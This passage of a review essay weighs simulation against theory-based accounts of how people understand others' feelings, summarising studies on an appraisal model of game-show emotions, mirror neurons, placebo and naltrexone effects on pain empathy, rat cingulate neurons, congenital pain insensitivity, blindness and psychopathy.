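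The researchers showed 554 people online a clip in which the presenter explained the rules and two players negotiated. For each of eight games, participants then saw a photograph of one player, the size of the pot (from $2 to $207,365) and both players' choices, but not how the player reacted. They predicted how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt and envy.

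The model makes the same predictions in three steps. It begins with inverse planning, using the player's choice to infer what the player wanted and what they expected the other player to do. Players may want money, but they may also dislike ending up with less or more than the other player, and they may care what the audience will think of their motives. For example, a player who chose to split was probably less interested in money and more confident that the other player would split.

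Next, the model calculates *appraisals*, which are evaluations of the outcome in the light of the player's wishes and expectations. There are four basic kinds:

- the achieved utility, or how good the outcome is by the player's own standards
- the prediction error, or how much better or worse it is than the player expected
- how much better or worse it would have been if the player had chosen differently
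- how much better or worse it would have been if the other player had chosen differently.

Suppose Arthur chooses to split a pot of $100,000, believing that there is an 80 per cent chance that Bella will split too. If we count only the money, he expects 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000. Bella steals, so he gets nothing, and his prediction error is −$40,000. He would have had $50,000 if she had split, but he would still have had nothing if he had stolen. So he has a lot to blame Bella for, and no financial reason to regret his own choice. The actual model also uses a logarithmic scale for money, weights the alternatives by their probability, and makes similar calculations about fairness and reputation.

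The last step predicts emotions from the appraisals, using weights the researchers fitted to the 554 people's predictions. Predicted gratitude, for instance, goes up when a player wins more than they expected and when the other player could have taken the money but didn't.

Houlihan and colleagues then tested the model on the predictions of another 1,512 people, who saw 20 players with brief descriptions such as "Software engineer at Google". The agreement between the model and these people was 0.854, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.762 when the model could not infer anything from the player's choice, and to 0.663 when it considered only money. People expected about as much joy from a player who split and won half the pot as from one who stole and won all of it, which was one problem for the money-only version.

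The model was less good at predicting how the players would differ. For example, people expected the software engineer to feel more envy than a city councilman if the other player betrayed him. The model's agreement with people's judgments of such differences was only 0.439, even though it had information from other participants' ratings about what each player cared about. But people also disagreed with one another about these differences, and the simpler versions of the model did much worse, at 0.089 and 0.116.

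These figures measure how well the model matches what people *think* players will feel. Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether the players felt it, but they mention an earlier study that comes closer. In that study, a computer program received people's ratings of 25 appraisals for about 6,000 real-life events and had to pick the emotion that the person involved had reported from 14 options. It was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing, so appraisals seem to carry a lot of information about real feelings. However, the program needed people to make the appraisals first.

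The game-show model represents envy as a number and has no envy of its own, so a system can match people's predictions quite closely without re-enacting the feeling, at least in one simple game. This doesn't show that people predict feelings that way. A simulation theorist could also point out that the weights came from 554 people who knew what envy was like. If those people simulated the players, the model learned from the results of their simulations.

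### Brains that predict by re-enacting

Neuroscientists often call the brain a prediction machine, but this doesn't by itself support the prediction account, because the brain's predictions could come from either a theory or a simulation. They usually mean *predictive coding*, in which the brain keeps predicting its next input and passes on only the difference between the prediction and the actual input. Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013), in *Theory of Mind*, propose that this applies to other people's goals, thoughts and personalities as well as to sights and sounds. If you expect your friend to be stoical, her calm response to the car door will produce little signal, while a scream will produce a large one and lead you to revise your view of her.

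In one well-known version of predictive coding, the prediction comes from a simulation. Kilner, Friston and Frith (2007), in *Predictive coding*, used the idea to explain how mirror neurons could help us understand what other people intend. The same movement can have several purposes. *Learning to understand others' actions* gives the example of a person in the street who raises a hand, perhaps to hail a taxi and perhaps to swat a wasp. A neuron that responded only to the sight of the movement wouldn't distinguish between these purposes. On Kilner and colleagues' account, the observer's brain infers an intention from the context, predicts the movement that should follow, and compares this with what the person does. If the two don't match, it tries another intention. *Understanding Activation Patterns in Shared Circuits* explains that the predictions may come from the models that control our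 own movements, so you would understand a tennis player's stroke using whatever guides your own.

Some evidence suggests that mirror neurons do more than respond to what is in view. In monkeys, mirror neurons for grasping also fired when an experimenter's hand disappeared behind a screen to grasp an object. The monkey couldn't see the grasp, so the activity must have come partly from an expectation. It is harder to show that this activity helps the monkey understand the action. *The affordance-matching hypothesis* reports Csibra's view that the observer first infers the goal from the context, including the other person's gaze and expression. The motor system then produces an action that would achieve this goal, and a match with the observed action confirms the inference. On this view, people re-enact what they see, but they have mostly understood it before they do.

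A brain that uses its own motor system to predict other people needs a way to avoid copying them. *Reflections on agranular architecture* suggests that the brain gives a lot of weight to error signals from a person's muscles and joints when they act, and very little when they watch someone else act. This could be the kind of separation that Mafessoni and Lachmann thought a noisy nervous system was unlikely to fully achieve.

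### Treating other people as oneself by default

Gordon accepts both predictive coding and inverse planning, but he thinks the planner we invert is our own. Simulation spares us from storing a theory, and he thinks it can also save effort the way video compression does. Most of a picture stays the same from one frame to the next, so a video file only needs to record the changes. Similarly, you could treat another person as yourself until a prediction fails, and then record only the difference.

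For instance, you see a stranger step around a puddle. You already take the puddle to be something to avoid, and if you keep that assumption when you consider the stranger, you can explain what he did. You don't need to inspect your own desires, as Goldman's version requires, or infer that the stranger shares them. If he walks straight into the puddle while looking at his phone, you correct for this by leaving the puddle out of the facts that guide him. Gordon thinks we treat emotional qualities similarly. A bear coming towards you is frightening, and you will expect anyone else in your position to find it frightening, but not someone watching from a safe distance.

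Pain fits this picture less well. Your own headache is no reason to think that the stranger has one, and Gordon agrees that we don't generally project our pains, hunger or other bodily sensations onto others. He suggests that infants acquire "export prohibitions" that stop them from doing so. This is plausible but complicates his account, because a rule about which states to carry over looks like a small piece of general knowledge about minds. The default of leaving everything as it is also doesn't explain how the sight of your friend's crushed fingers leads you to attribute a pain that you don't feel yourself.

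Brain evidence so far doesn't decide between Gordon and a theory-theorist. In a study by Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell, people judged whether strangers would, for example, fear speaking in public or enjoy winter sports. The more the preference they attributed to a stranger differed from their own, the more active their medial prefrontal cortex was, a region behind the forehead. Koster-Hale and Saxe think this happens because people assume that strangers share their preferences and then register an error. Gordon replies that people needn't assume anything, because they would get the same result by failing to change their own preferences when they consider someone else.

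### What would tell the accounts apart?

An inverse planner contains a planner, and its success doesn't show whether that planner is the observer's own or a theory of how people plan. Baker and colleagues accept that their models are compatible with both possibilities, although one of them, Saxe, had argued against simulation four years earlier. They suggest measuring how people plan in a particular setting, then checking whether each person's own habits predict how that person interprets others. Suppose you always keep well away from walls, even when it makes your route longer. If you use your own planner to understand a woman who walks close to a wall, you may conclude that she wants something there. Someone with an accurate theory of how most people walk would see nothing unusual.

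Three signs would suggest that someone is simulating another person's feelings: she uses the same mental processes to predict a feeling as to have it, her errors are biased towards what she would feel herself, and she fails to predict feelings she can't have. If she is only applying a theory, we have no particular reason to expect all three.

The most direct sign of simulation is that people reuse their own planning process to predict someone else, leaving aside the worry that this is just a way of applying a tacit theory. Gordon points out that watching someone else move can interfere with your own movements, and that the interference is greater when the other person is reaching for a visible goal. This suggests that the two tasks compete for the same resources, but it doesn't show that you need those resources to understand the other person, since the interference could be a side effect.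 Stronger evidence would be that disrupting the process makes people worse at predicting others but no worse at reasoning in general. Activity in the same brain region is weaker evidence, because one region can have several functions.

Errors that lean towards the self need careful interpretation because some leaning may be reasonable, as with the students and the "REPENT" sign. Suppose you ask nine people whether they are afraid of the dentist, and three say they are. You are afraid too. If you count yourself as one person out of ten, you should estimate that 40 per cent of people are afraid. If you estimate 60 per cent, you are giving your own fear as much weight as six other people's answers, which is hard to justify unless you have reason to think you are unusually typical.

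A temporary state would be an even better test. Your fear after a horror film is no evidence of how a stranger in a lift feels. If you judge the stranger to be more afraid than you otherwise would, your own fear has probably affected the prediction. Finding no such error would be less informative, because a good simulator might correct for it, and Gordon's export prohibitions would prevent some errors of this kind. Someone using a false theory should instead make mistakes that follow from its claims, as the four-year-olds seemed to do when they answered about the hidden bead.

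The third mark of simulation is that people predict a feeling poorly when they can't feel it themselves. If you predict fear by using your own fear system, losing that system should make you worse at predicting fear, but not necessarily envy. If you rely on stored knowledge, you should do about as well as before. Patients who lack a feeling can therefore provide some of the most useful evidence, but the test is imperfect. Someone who lost the ability to feel fear as an adult may remember what it was like, or may have learned general facts about fear by simulating it for years. The injury may also have damaged her knowledge.

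Someone who has never been able to have a particular feeling could still have learned a lot about it from cues and from what other people say. The best questions would therefore be about situations that person is unlikely to have heard about. A woman who has never felt pain may know that shutting a finger in a car door hurts, but have no idea whether it is worse to pull off a plaster slowly or quickly.

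## Do we feel others' pain with the same brain processes as our own?

If wincing at a friend's crushed fingers is part of simulating her pain, your brain should produce the wince with some of the processes it uses when your own fingers hurt. Neuroscientists call processes used in both cases *shared representations*. Finding them would support the simulation account, but it would not show that we need them to understand what someone feels.

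### From mirror neurons to couples in a scanner

Research on this question began with movement. In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma discovered *mirror neurons*, which respond both when a monkey makes a movement and when it sees the same movement made. They found these cells in the ventral premotor cortex of macaques, a region that helps control the hands. *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex* notes that researchers have since described such cells in other parts of the macaque brain and in humans. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* reports that some have also proposed that we share feelings in the same way.

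A cell that fires for grasping isn't evidence about pain, and scientists can rarely put electrodes into a human brain to look for cells that fire for pain. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, mention reports of just one such neuron in a human patient. Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen.

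In the best-known study, from 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat beside the scanner. Electrodes gave painful or harmless shocks to her hand or his. A coloured cue showed who would get the next shock and whether it would hurt, so she knew when he was in pain without seeing his face. The anterior insula (the front part of a fold deep in the side of the brain) and part of the anterior cingulate cortex (near the midline, behind the forehead) became more active both when she was in pain and when he was. Regions that register where a pain is and what it feels like, including the somatosensory cortex, responded only to her own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that we share the unpleasantness of another person's pain but not the bodily sensation.

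Many other studies have found activity in the same two regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate. By the time *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (Fallon, Roberts and Stancak, 2020) pooled 39 studies with 1,112 participants, researchers treated these regions as the core of the brain's response to others' pain.

### Why overlap in a scanner is not enough

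Your own pain and someone else's can activate the same region of your brain without involving the same process. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, point out that a brain scanner measures activity in small cubes, called voxels, each containing thousands of neurons. If one set of neurons in a voxel responds to your pain and a different set responds to your friend's, the scans will look alike.

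Even if the same neurons respond to your own pain and to someone else's, their activity may not be specific to pain. The insula and the cingulate also become active during demanding mental tasks and in response to almost anything striking. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, note that these were among the regions most often active in a database of more than 3,500 imaging studies of all kinds. Parts of the cingulate that respond to pain can become active even in people born unable to feel it. Timmers, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, add that a similar network is involved in empathy for unpleasant states other than pain. So when your friend's hand is caught in a car door, the response you share might be alarm, which you could feel without feeling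 anything like pain.

### Comparing patterns instead of amounts

A finer method compares the pattern of activity across voxels. Suppose a region has four voxels. Your pain produces activity of 8, 2, 6 and 4, and your friend's pain produces 6, 6, 4 and 4. The average is 5 in both cases, so an ordinary analysis would show an overlap. But the patterns are unrelated, because knowing which voxels are above average for your pain doesn't help you guess which are above average for hers.

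Krishnan and colleagues used this approach across the whole brain. Their 28 participants felt painful heat on a forearm or foot, and also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining that the injuries were happening to them. The researchers first tested a pattern that earlier studies had developed to track physical pain. It distinguished the strongest heat from the mildest in all 28 people, but distinguished the worse injuries in the pictures in only 32 per cent of them, no better than guessing.

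They then trained a second pattern to predict how people rated the pictures, testing it each time on someone whose data they had left out of the training. This pattern identified the worse injuries in every participant but the stronger heat in only 64 per cent, which is not reliably better than chance in a group of this size. It drew on regions that people use to think about others' thoughts, as the prediction account would suggest. These results are some evidence against the simulation account, especially because participants had been told to imagine the injuries in their own bodies.

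However, the two conditions differed in more than whose pain it was. One involved heat on the skin and the other a photograph of a stranger. These might produce different brain patterns for reasons unrelated to empathy. Krishnan and colleagues found much the same result after excluding the visual cortex, so looking at pictures doesn't fully explain the difference. But their test could easily have missed a weak resemblance between the patterns.

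Later work has found more in common. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) found similar patterns of brain activity for pictures of injured limbs and pictures of pained faces. Those are both ways of seeing someone else's pain, but *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reports that other pattern analyses have found signs of sharing between people's own pain and others' pain, in the middle and front of the insula.

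The findings may conflict partly because researchers test the brain patterns on different tasks. According to Carrillo and colleagues, a program trained to detect from an observer's brain activity whether another person is in pain can also detect whether the observer is in pain, but a program trained to estimate how much pain the other person is in can't estimate the observer's own. A general signal that something bad is happening would be enough for the first task but not the second. Krishnan and colleagues also raise the possibility that the shared patterns reflect such a signal, because the patterns that earlier studies identified as shared had also responded to disgust and unfairness.

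### Does a fake painkiller weaken empathy?

Pattern analysis still only shows which brain activity goes with which experience. A stronger test is to change how much pain people feel themselves and see whether their empathy changes too.

Rütgen and colleagues gave half of 120 students a placebo and told them it was an expensive and highly effective painkiller. To make the pill seem to work, they gave these students weaker shocks while pretending the strength hadn't changed. In the scanner, each student received shocks and also saw signals that a woman in the room was receiving them. She was an accomplice who felt nothing, and the students knew she hadn't taken the pill.

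After excluding 18 students, the researchers found that the placebo group rated both their own pain and the woman's lower than the other students did, and found hers less unpleasant to witness. Measured as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, the gaps were 0.79 for their own pain, 0.52 for hers and 0.44 for the unpleasantness. The placebo group also had less activity in the insula and cingulate, by similar amounts whether they or the woman received the shock, although the right insula showed no clear drop when she did. In an earlier, similar experiment, the same researchers had found a similar effect on a brain wave associated with pain.

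A second experiment tested whether the body's own opioids, which help to produce placebo pain relief, were involved. All 50 people in the final analysis received the fake painkiller. Half also received naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, and the other half received a second placebo. The naltrexone group gave higher ratings for their own pain (*d* = 0.62), the other person's pain (0.70) and how unpleasant it was to witness that pain (0.63). Blocking the opioids had apparently undone both the pain relief and the loss of empathy. Unlike the first experiment, this one did not include brain scans. Rütgen and colleagues acknowledge that naltrexone may have affected empathy only indirectly, by restoring people's own pain.

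These are the strongest results in favour of shared representations, but they have weaknesses. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded ten people from the placebo group because the placebo hadn't worked on them, but they could not screen the control group in the same way. The people who remained in the placebo group may have been unusually suggestible, and suggestible people may also be more inclined to give the answers they think an experimenter wants.

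The effect on empathy doesn't always appear, either. In Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, 45 people who had received a placebo painkiller put less physical effort into reducing someone else's pain than 45 who had not, but the two groups did not differ in empathy. Across both groups, people who found the other person's pain more unpleasant chose to help more often. This suggests a link between shared feeling and helping but doesn't show that one causes the other.

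### Do you feel it in the same hand?

There is some evidence that people also share the bodily side of pain. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors* describes experiments in which people watched a needle go into someone's hand or foot. The researchers stimulated the observer's brain with a magnetic pulse and measured how strongly the observer's muscles twitched. The twitch was weaker in the muscle corresponding to the one being pierced, and the size of the reduction correlated with the observer's ratings of the sensory qualities of the other person's pain. The reaction seems to match the other person's body precisely, but it could be a by-product of noticing where the needle went, because the researchers used the pulse only to measure the reaction, not to interfere with it.

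Hartmann, Riva and colleagues tested the bodily match more directly, by weakening pain in one hand. They told people that the gel on their right hand was a powerful local anaesthetic and the gel on their left was inactive. In fact, neither gel had an active ingredient. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They kept recruiting until they had 45 people on whom the placebo worked, excluding 20 on whom it didn't. On a scale from 0 to 8, these 45 rated painful shocks about 1.6 points lower on the right hand than on the left.

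They then looked at pictures of hands in everyday accidents, photographed as if the hands were their own. If people understand an injured right hand by simulating pain in their own right hand, the gel should have made those injuries seem milder, but it didn't. After subtracting the ratings for harmless pictures, the average pain rating was 5.42 for right hands and 5.38 for left hands. The pictures of right hands were also no less unpleasant to look at, and activity in the somatosensory cortex didn't differ between hands. The insula was more active for right hands, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, perhaps because everyone in the study was right-handed and paid that hand more attention.

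This is good evidence against a simple version of bodily simulation, in which you process the other person's injury as if it were happening to your own body in its current state. The result could still fit a more careful simulation that accounted for the person in the picture not having used the gel.

The placebo may have had a more general effect. Another group, who rated the same painful pictures without any gel to check that the pictures were suitable, found them more unpleasant (5.05 on average, compared with 4.08), though both groups thought the injuries were about equally painful for the person hurt. This is weak evidence, because Hartmann and colleagues made the comparison only after their main prediction had failed, and the two groups did somewhat different tasks. But it fits the idea that people share the unpleasantness of pain without sharing its location.

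### When naltrexone had the opposite effect

The placebo studies all relied on making people expect less pain, and that expectation might also affect how they judge someone else's pain. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this problem by giving people naltrexone without a fake painkiller. The 35 participants with usable data took naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another. On both days, they believed the pill was meant to improve the brain scan.

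The researchers expected that blocking the body's opioids with naltrexone would increase people's own pain and their empathy. Instead, people on the drug rated their own shocks as less painful (*d* = −0.43) and found it less unpleasant to watch another person receive shocks (−0.36). Their ratings of the other person's pain also fell slightly, but not significantly (−0.21). The drug had no clear effect on how long people could keep a hand in cold water, and a technical fault made the brain scans unusable.

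Braunstein and colleagues think the first two effects point to a shared opioid mechanism, mainly for the emotional side of pain, because both went in the same direction. They note that earlier studies of psilocybin, MDMA and alcohol also found effects on shared feeling but not on judgements of what others feel. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The drug did the opposite of what they had predicted, and the effects were small for a study of this size. One rating fell significantly and another did not, but this doesn't show that the drug affected them differently, because −0.36 and −0.21 are not far apart. Braunstein and colleagues add that other laboratories still need to replicate the placebo studies, although one other group has reported similar effects on empathy from paracetamol.

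Overall, the human experiments provide better evidence that we share the unpleasantness of other people's pain than that we share the bodily sensation. Even the shared unpleasantness may not be specific to pain. In another experiment that Hartmann, Riva and colleagues describe, a placebo painkiller also reduced people's reactions to unpleasant touch, whether they or someone else was being touched, though an opioid blocker reversed only the placebo's effects on pain.

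### Cells that respond to two rats' pain

Experiments on rats can avoid the problem that a voxel contains so many cells. Carrillo and colleagues used fine probes to record activity in the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 rats while each watched another rat receive electric shocks to its feet. They also recorded activity when the observer was exposed to a heat laser, meant to cause pain, and when it heard a tone it had learned to associate with shocks, meant to cause fear.

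Carrillo and colleagues followed 84 individual cells through all three conditions. Of the 59 that responded to the other rat's shocks, 28 also responded to the laser, and only 3 of those responded to the tone as well. They call the cells that responded to both the shocks and the laser *emotional mirror neurons*. Rats squeaked when shocked but not in the same way when hit by the laser, so the cells weren't simply responding to squeaks. Cells that responded to different things lay side by side, which could explain why pain is hard to distinguish from other unpleasant states in brain scans.

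The cells also seemed to encode both animals' pain in a similar way. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from the cells' activity could also estimate the strength of the laser on the observer, with a correlation of 0.66. A program trained on the laser failed to estimate the shocks from all the suitable cells (0.13), but succeeded with only the 11 that responded clearly to both rats' pain (0.60). So the rat's response to its own pain seems to overlap with its response to another's, though much of it is separate.

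To find out whether the region matters for behaviour, Carrillo and colleagues temporarily silenced it in six other rats with the drug muscimol and gave eight more rats salt water instead. Rats normally freeze when they see another rat being shocked. The muscimol rats froze much less, but they froze as much as the salt water rats when they heard the tone, so the drug hadn't just made them unable to feel fear or to freeze. The result also suggests that rats don't treat the sight of another rat in pain like any other learned warning, although a simple version of the prediction account might lead us to expect that they would.

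The experiment doesn't show that mirror neurons themselves cause the freezing, because muscimol silenced every cell in the area. It also doesn't show that rats have affective empathy, because a rat could catch distress without knowing that it belongs to the other rat. Keysers and Gazzola, who were also part of Carrillo's team, think this contagion may have evolved to protect the observer, since a squealing neighbour is a sign of danger (*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, 2023). They report that rodents will hide or escape from a distressed companion's situation if they can, which helps the observer but not the companion. Rats and mice given a choice of two companions also tend to approach the one in an altered emotional state, they report. It would be useful to know whether rats still do this when the cingulate is silenced. If they did, they could apparently still tell who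 was in distress without catching it.

### Does the drug dull the prediction or the reaction?

Someone who holds the prediction account can accept most of these results. On this view, you first work out that your friend is in pain, by whatever means, and then feel bad about it. A drug that dulls your own feelings would make you mind her pain less, but you would know just as well that her hand hurt. The insula and cingulate would be part of how you react to her pain, rather than how you learn about it.

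Braunstein and colleagues' results fit this interpretation fairly well, because naltrexone reduced people's discomfort without clearly changing their estimates of the other person's pain. The 2015 placebo experiment fits less well, because people who felt less pain themselves also said that the woman felt less. Simulation explains this directly if they used their own dulled response as a guide to hers and didn't fully correct for the pill. But as with the students and the "REPENT" sign, they could also have reasoned from the shocks they had just felt to how much hers hurt, without allowing enough for the fact that she hadn't taken a pill.

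The experiments can't separate these explanations because they left participants little to work out. A coloured signal showed whether each shock was painful, and a photograph of a pained or neutral face appeared with it. A better test would require an observer to judge for herself how much pain different people were in. Suppose three patients rate their own pain at 3, 5 and 8, and an observer who has taken a painkiller guesses 2, 4 and 7. She has underestimated all three but can still tell exactly how they differ, so the drug has only changed how she uses the rating scale. If she guesses 4 for each patient, she has lost the ability to tell them apart, which would be much better evidence that she needs her own capacity for pain to understand theirs.

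## What happens when a feeling, or the sharing of it, is missing?

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain because they have *congenital insensitivity to pain*, a rare inherited condition of the nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals. If we judge other people's pain by simulating it, these people should be bad at judging it. Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist at a pain centre in Paris, and his colleagues tested this in two studies.

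### Judging pain without ever having felt it

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain to a larger group who felt pain normally. The patients didn't grimace, pull away or show any discomfort when the researchers pricked and pinched them, pressed hard on their bodies or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 °C.

Everyone then judged other people's pain in three ways. They rated how much described situations would hurt, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. They looked for pain in people's facial expressions. They also watched video clips of accidents without seeing the injured person's face or hearing any cries. *Misery and Empathy*, by the blogger Neurocritic (2006), mentions clips of a boxer badly straining an ankle and a gymnast falling from a bar.

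The patients rated the described situations much as other people did, and they saw about as much pain in the faces. But they gave the accidents lower ratings and found them less upsetting to watch.

This is roughly what a simulation theorist should expect. A patient can learn from other people what a grimace means and that dental drilling hurts more than a mosquito bite. She has probably never heard how much it hurts to miss a jump from a diving board, so she has to work it out, and having felt pain seems to help with that. But as in Stotland's heat experiment, people who have felt pain could be relying on memory rather than simulation. It is also unclear how wrong the patients were, because their ratings were compared with other participants' ratings, and nobody had measured how much pain the people in the clips were in.

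The patients also differed from one another more than the other participants. Those who said in a questionnaire that they tend to feel other people's emotions strongly saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents. People who could feel pain showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues conclude that someone who can't resonate with an injury may badly underestimate it unless she is empathic enough to make up for this. That is plausible, but a soft-hearted patient might also rate everything as more painful because she is upset, without being any better at telling a bad injury from a mild one. The correlation is also based on only 12 patients.

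### What their brains did

In 2009, Danziger and two colleagues scanned 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 people who can while they watched body parts being injured and faces expressing pain. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Danziger says the team expected a huge difference between the groups but found the contrary. The anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate became active in the patients too. Many researchers had taken activity in these regions as evidence that we re-enact other people's pain, but the patients had no pain of their own to re-enact.

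In *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, Jarrett (2009) describes two differences between the groups. More activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal among people who could feel pain, but not among the patients. Higher scores on an empathy questionnaire went with more activity near the midline of the brain, in regions that help people take another's perspective, but only among the patients. Patients who empathised seem to have done so by thinking about the other person, which Danziger calls "far from automatic". The team couldn't check the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, because nearby bone interfered with the signal.

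*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that the patients' brains may also have developed differently because they never felt pain. If so, the studies show that a person can recognise pain and be troubled by it without having felt any, but not that the rest of us do it in the same way. The placebo studies are better evidence about the rest of us, because they dull pain in people who have always been able to feel it.

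Results from people who lose sensation as adults are hard to interpret. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with complete spinal cord injuries scored lower than others on questionnaires about perspective-taking and empathic concern. But chronic pain seems to make people with such injuries less inclined to respond kindly to others, so it may explain the lower scores better than the loss of sensation does.

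### Could distress stand in for pain?

A simulation theorist can reply that the patients simulate using a different feeling. They have known fear, grief and rejection, and Danziger's team suggested that they might draw on this kind of suffering when they see someone injured.

The reply makes more sense if pain consists of several parts. Zaki, Wager and colleagues (2016), in *The Anatomy of Suffering*, list what happens when you hit your hand with a hammer. You register the pain's location, strength and crushing quality, but you also feel bad, become agitated, attend to your hand, want the pain to stop and learn to be more careful. Most of these can happen without pain. Someone who has never felt pain can still be agitated and want something to stop, so she could simulate that much of another person's experience. Similarly, the philosophers de Vignemont and Jacob, in *What Is It like to Feel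 Another's Pain?*, define empathetic pain as imagining the emotional part of pain and contagious pain as imagining the bodily part.

*Pain suffering and the self* reports that when people born without a limb see an injury to the body part they lack, only brain regions associated with emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula, become significantly more active. This fits the idea that people can share the distress without the bodily sensation. But these people have felt pain elsewhere in their bodies, so it is less surprising that an injury distresses them.

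The reply leaves open what causes the distress. A patient who sees an ankle bend the wrong way, but can't see the person's face, has to recognise somehow that this is bad before she can feel bad about it. Perhaps she has learned to be alarmed by the sight. Or perhaps she imagines her own ankle bending like that and is alarmed at the damage, since she knows that she wouldn't notice an injury unless she saw it. In that case she would be simulating her own alarm instead of the other person's pain, which could explain why her pain ratings are too low.

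The reply also risks making the simulation account impossible to test. If any unpleasant feeling can stand in for any other, no patient who lacks a feeling could count against the account. Simulation theorists therefore need to predict particular mistakes. Someone who uses her own distress to judge other people's pain should overrate injuries that look horrible but hardly hurt, and underrate painful conditions that are invisible, such as a kidney stone.

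The two studies show that people can recognise pain in a face or from a description without ever having felt it, though they may need to have felt it to judge an unfamiliar injury as well as others do. The studies don't show that prediction alone is enough for empathy, because the patients had many other unpleasant feelings to draw on.

### Knowing what others see

Blindness allows a similar test, with sight in place of pain. For their 2009 paper *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe scanned the brains of sighted people and people blind from birth as they listened to short stories. In some stories a person came to believe something by seeing it, and in others by hearing it. For example, a woman might see her husband's car outside and conclude that he is home. The blind listeners used much the same brain regions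 as the sighted ones to think about these beliefs, and the regions responded similarly whether the belief came from seeing or hearing.

So people can think about what others learn by seeing without ever having seen anything themselves. Blind people hear others talk about sight all the time, and they can learn that sighted people know about things in front of them when the light is on. Theory-theorists have this kind of general knowledge in mind. But a simulation theorist can reply as before, with hearing as the neighbouring experience. A blind man could imagine *hearing* the car pull up and reach the same conclusion about where the husband is.

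The stories were about beliefs, and the belief that the husband is home is the same whether it comes from sight or hearing. A blind listener can therefore identify the belief correctly without knowing what it is like to see a car. Feelings are different. If empathy with someone in pain requires awareness of what such pain feels like, as some philosophers hold, then correctly believing that the person is in pain isn't enough.

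### Psychopathy and the instruction to empathise

People with *psychopathy*, a personality disorder marked by callousness and often by manipulation, can feel pain themselves. They are the usual example of people who understand others without caring about them. But people with more psychopathic traits can also be worse at judging what others feel, especially when nobody asks them to.

A common explanation of psychopathy is that people with the condition can't share other people's feelings. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert and colleagues (2013) tested this by scanning 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched video clips of emotional interactions between hands, including some in which one hand was hurt. The participants also experienced similar interactions with their own hands, so the researchers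 could identify the brain regions involved and check how active they were during the clips.

When the participants just watched the clips, these regions were less active in the offenders than in the other participants. The researchers then told everyone to try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling, and the difference between the groups became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues conclude that psychopathy is not simply an inability to share what others feel. The offenders apparently could share these feelings but were less likely to do so without being asked.

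If that is right, psychopathy must have some other cause. A person with psychopathy might not bother to share others' feelings because he pays little attention to other people, or because their feelings are not rewarding to him. Telling him to empathise would then get him to use an ability he already had, at least during the experiment.

However, the evidence for this comes only from brain scans, so *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative". The instruction made the gap smaller but didn't clearly remove it. The offenders may also have followed the instruction by imagining their own hands being hurt, which someone could do without any interest in the person on the screen.

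*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) provides some support for this last possibility. The researchers scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high on a standard checklist for psychopathy. When the high scorers imagined painful situations happening to themselves, the network associated with empathy for pain responded normally, including the anterior insula. When they imagined the same things happening to someone else, the pattern of activity was atypical, as were the connections between the insula, the amygdala and regions behind the forehead that help people assign value to things. So it may matter a lot whether people told to "feel with him" imagine that the hand is their own or that it is his.

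Neither study measured whether the offenders became kinder. *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders* (Mayer et al., 2018) did measure this, in violent offenders who would not all have been psychopaths. Participants watched either a neutral video or one meant to arouse empathy, then played a game deciding how much to share with another person. The offenders shared less than other people overall, but both groups shared considerably more after the empathy video. This suggests that arousing empathy can make even a usually callous person more generous, although the video could have increased concern without making anyone share a feeling.

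Psychopathy is therefore better evidence about what is sufficient for caring than about what is necessary for it. Offenders with psychopathy may not care about a person who is slapped, even if they can predict that the slap will hurt and can produce something like the matching brain activity when told to. This doesn't show that people must share feelings to care, because whatever reduces the sharing in psychopathy might separately reduce the caring. The suggestion that distress can stand in for pain doesn't help much either, because an offender who feels some distress at a slap may still have no wish to help.

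### Alexithymia and autism

About 10 per cent of people have *alexithymia*, meaning they find it hard to identify and describe their own feelings. If we use our own emotions to understand other people's, people with alexithymia should also have trouble with empathy. Around half of autistic people have severe alexithymia, which might explain why some studies have found less empathy in autism.

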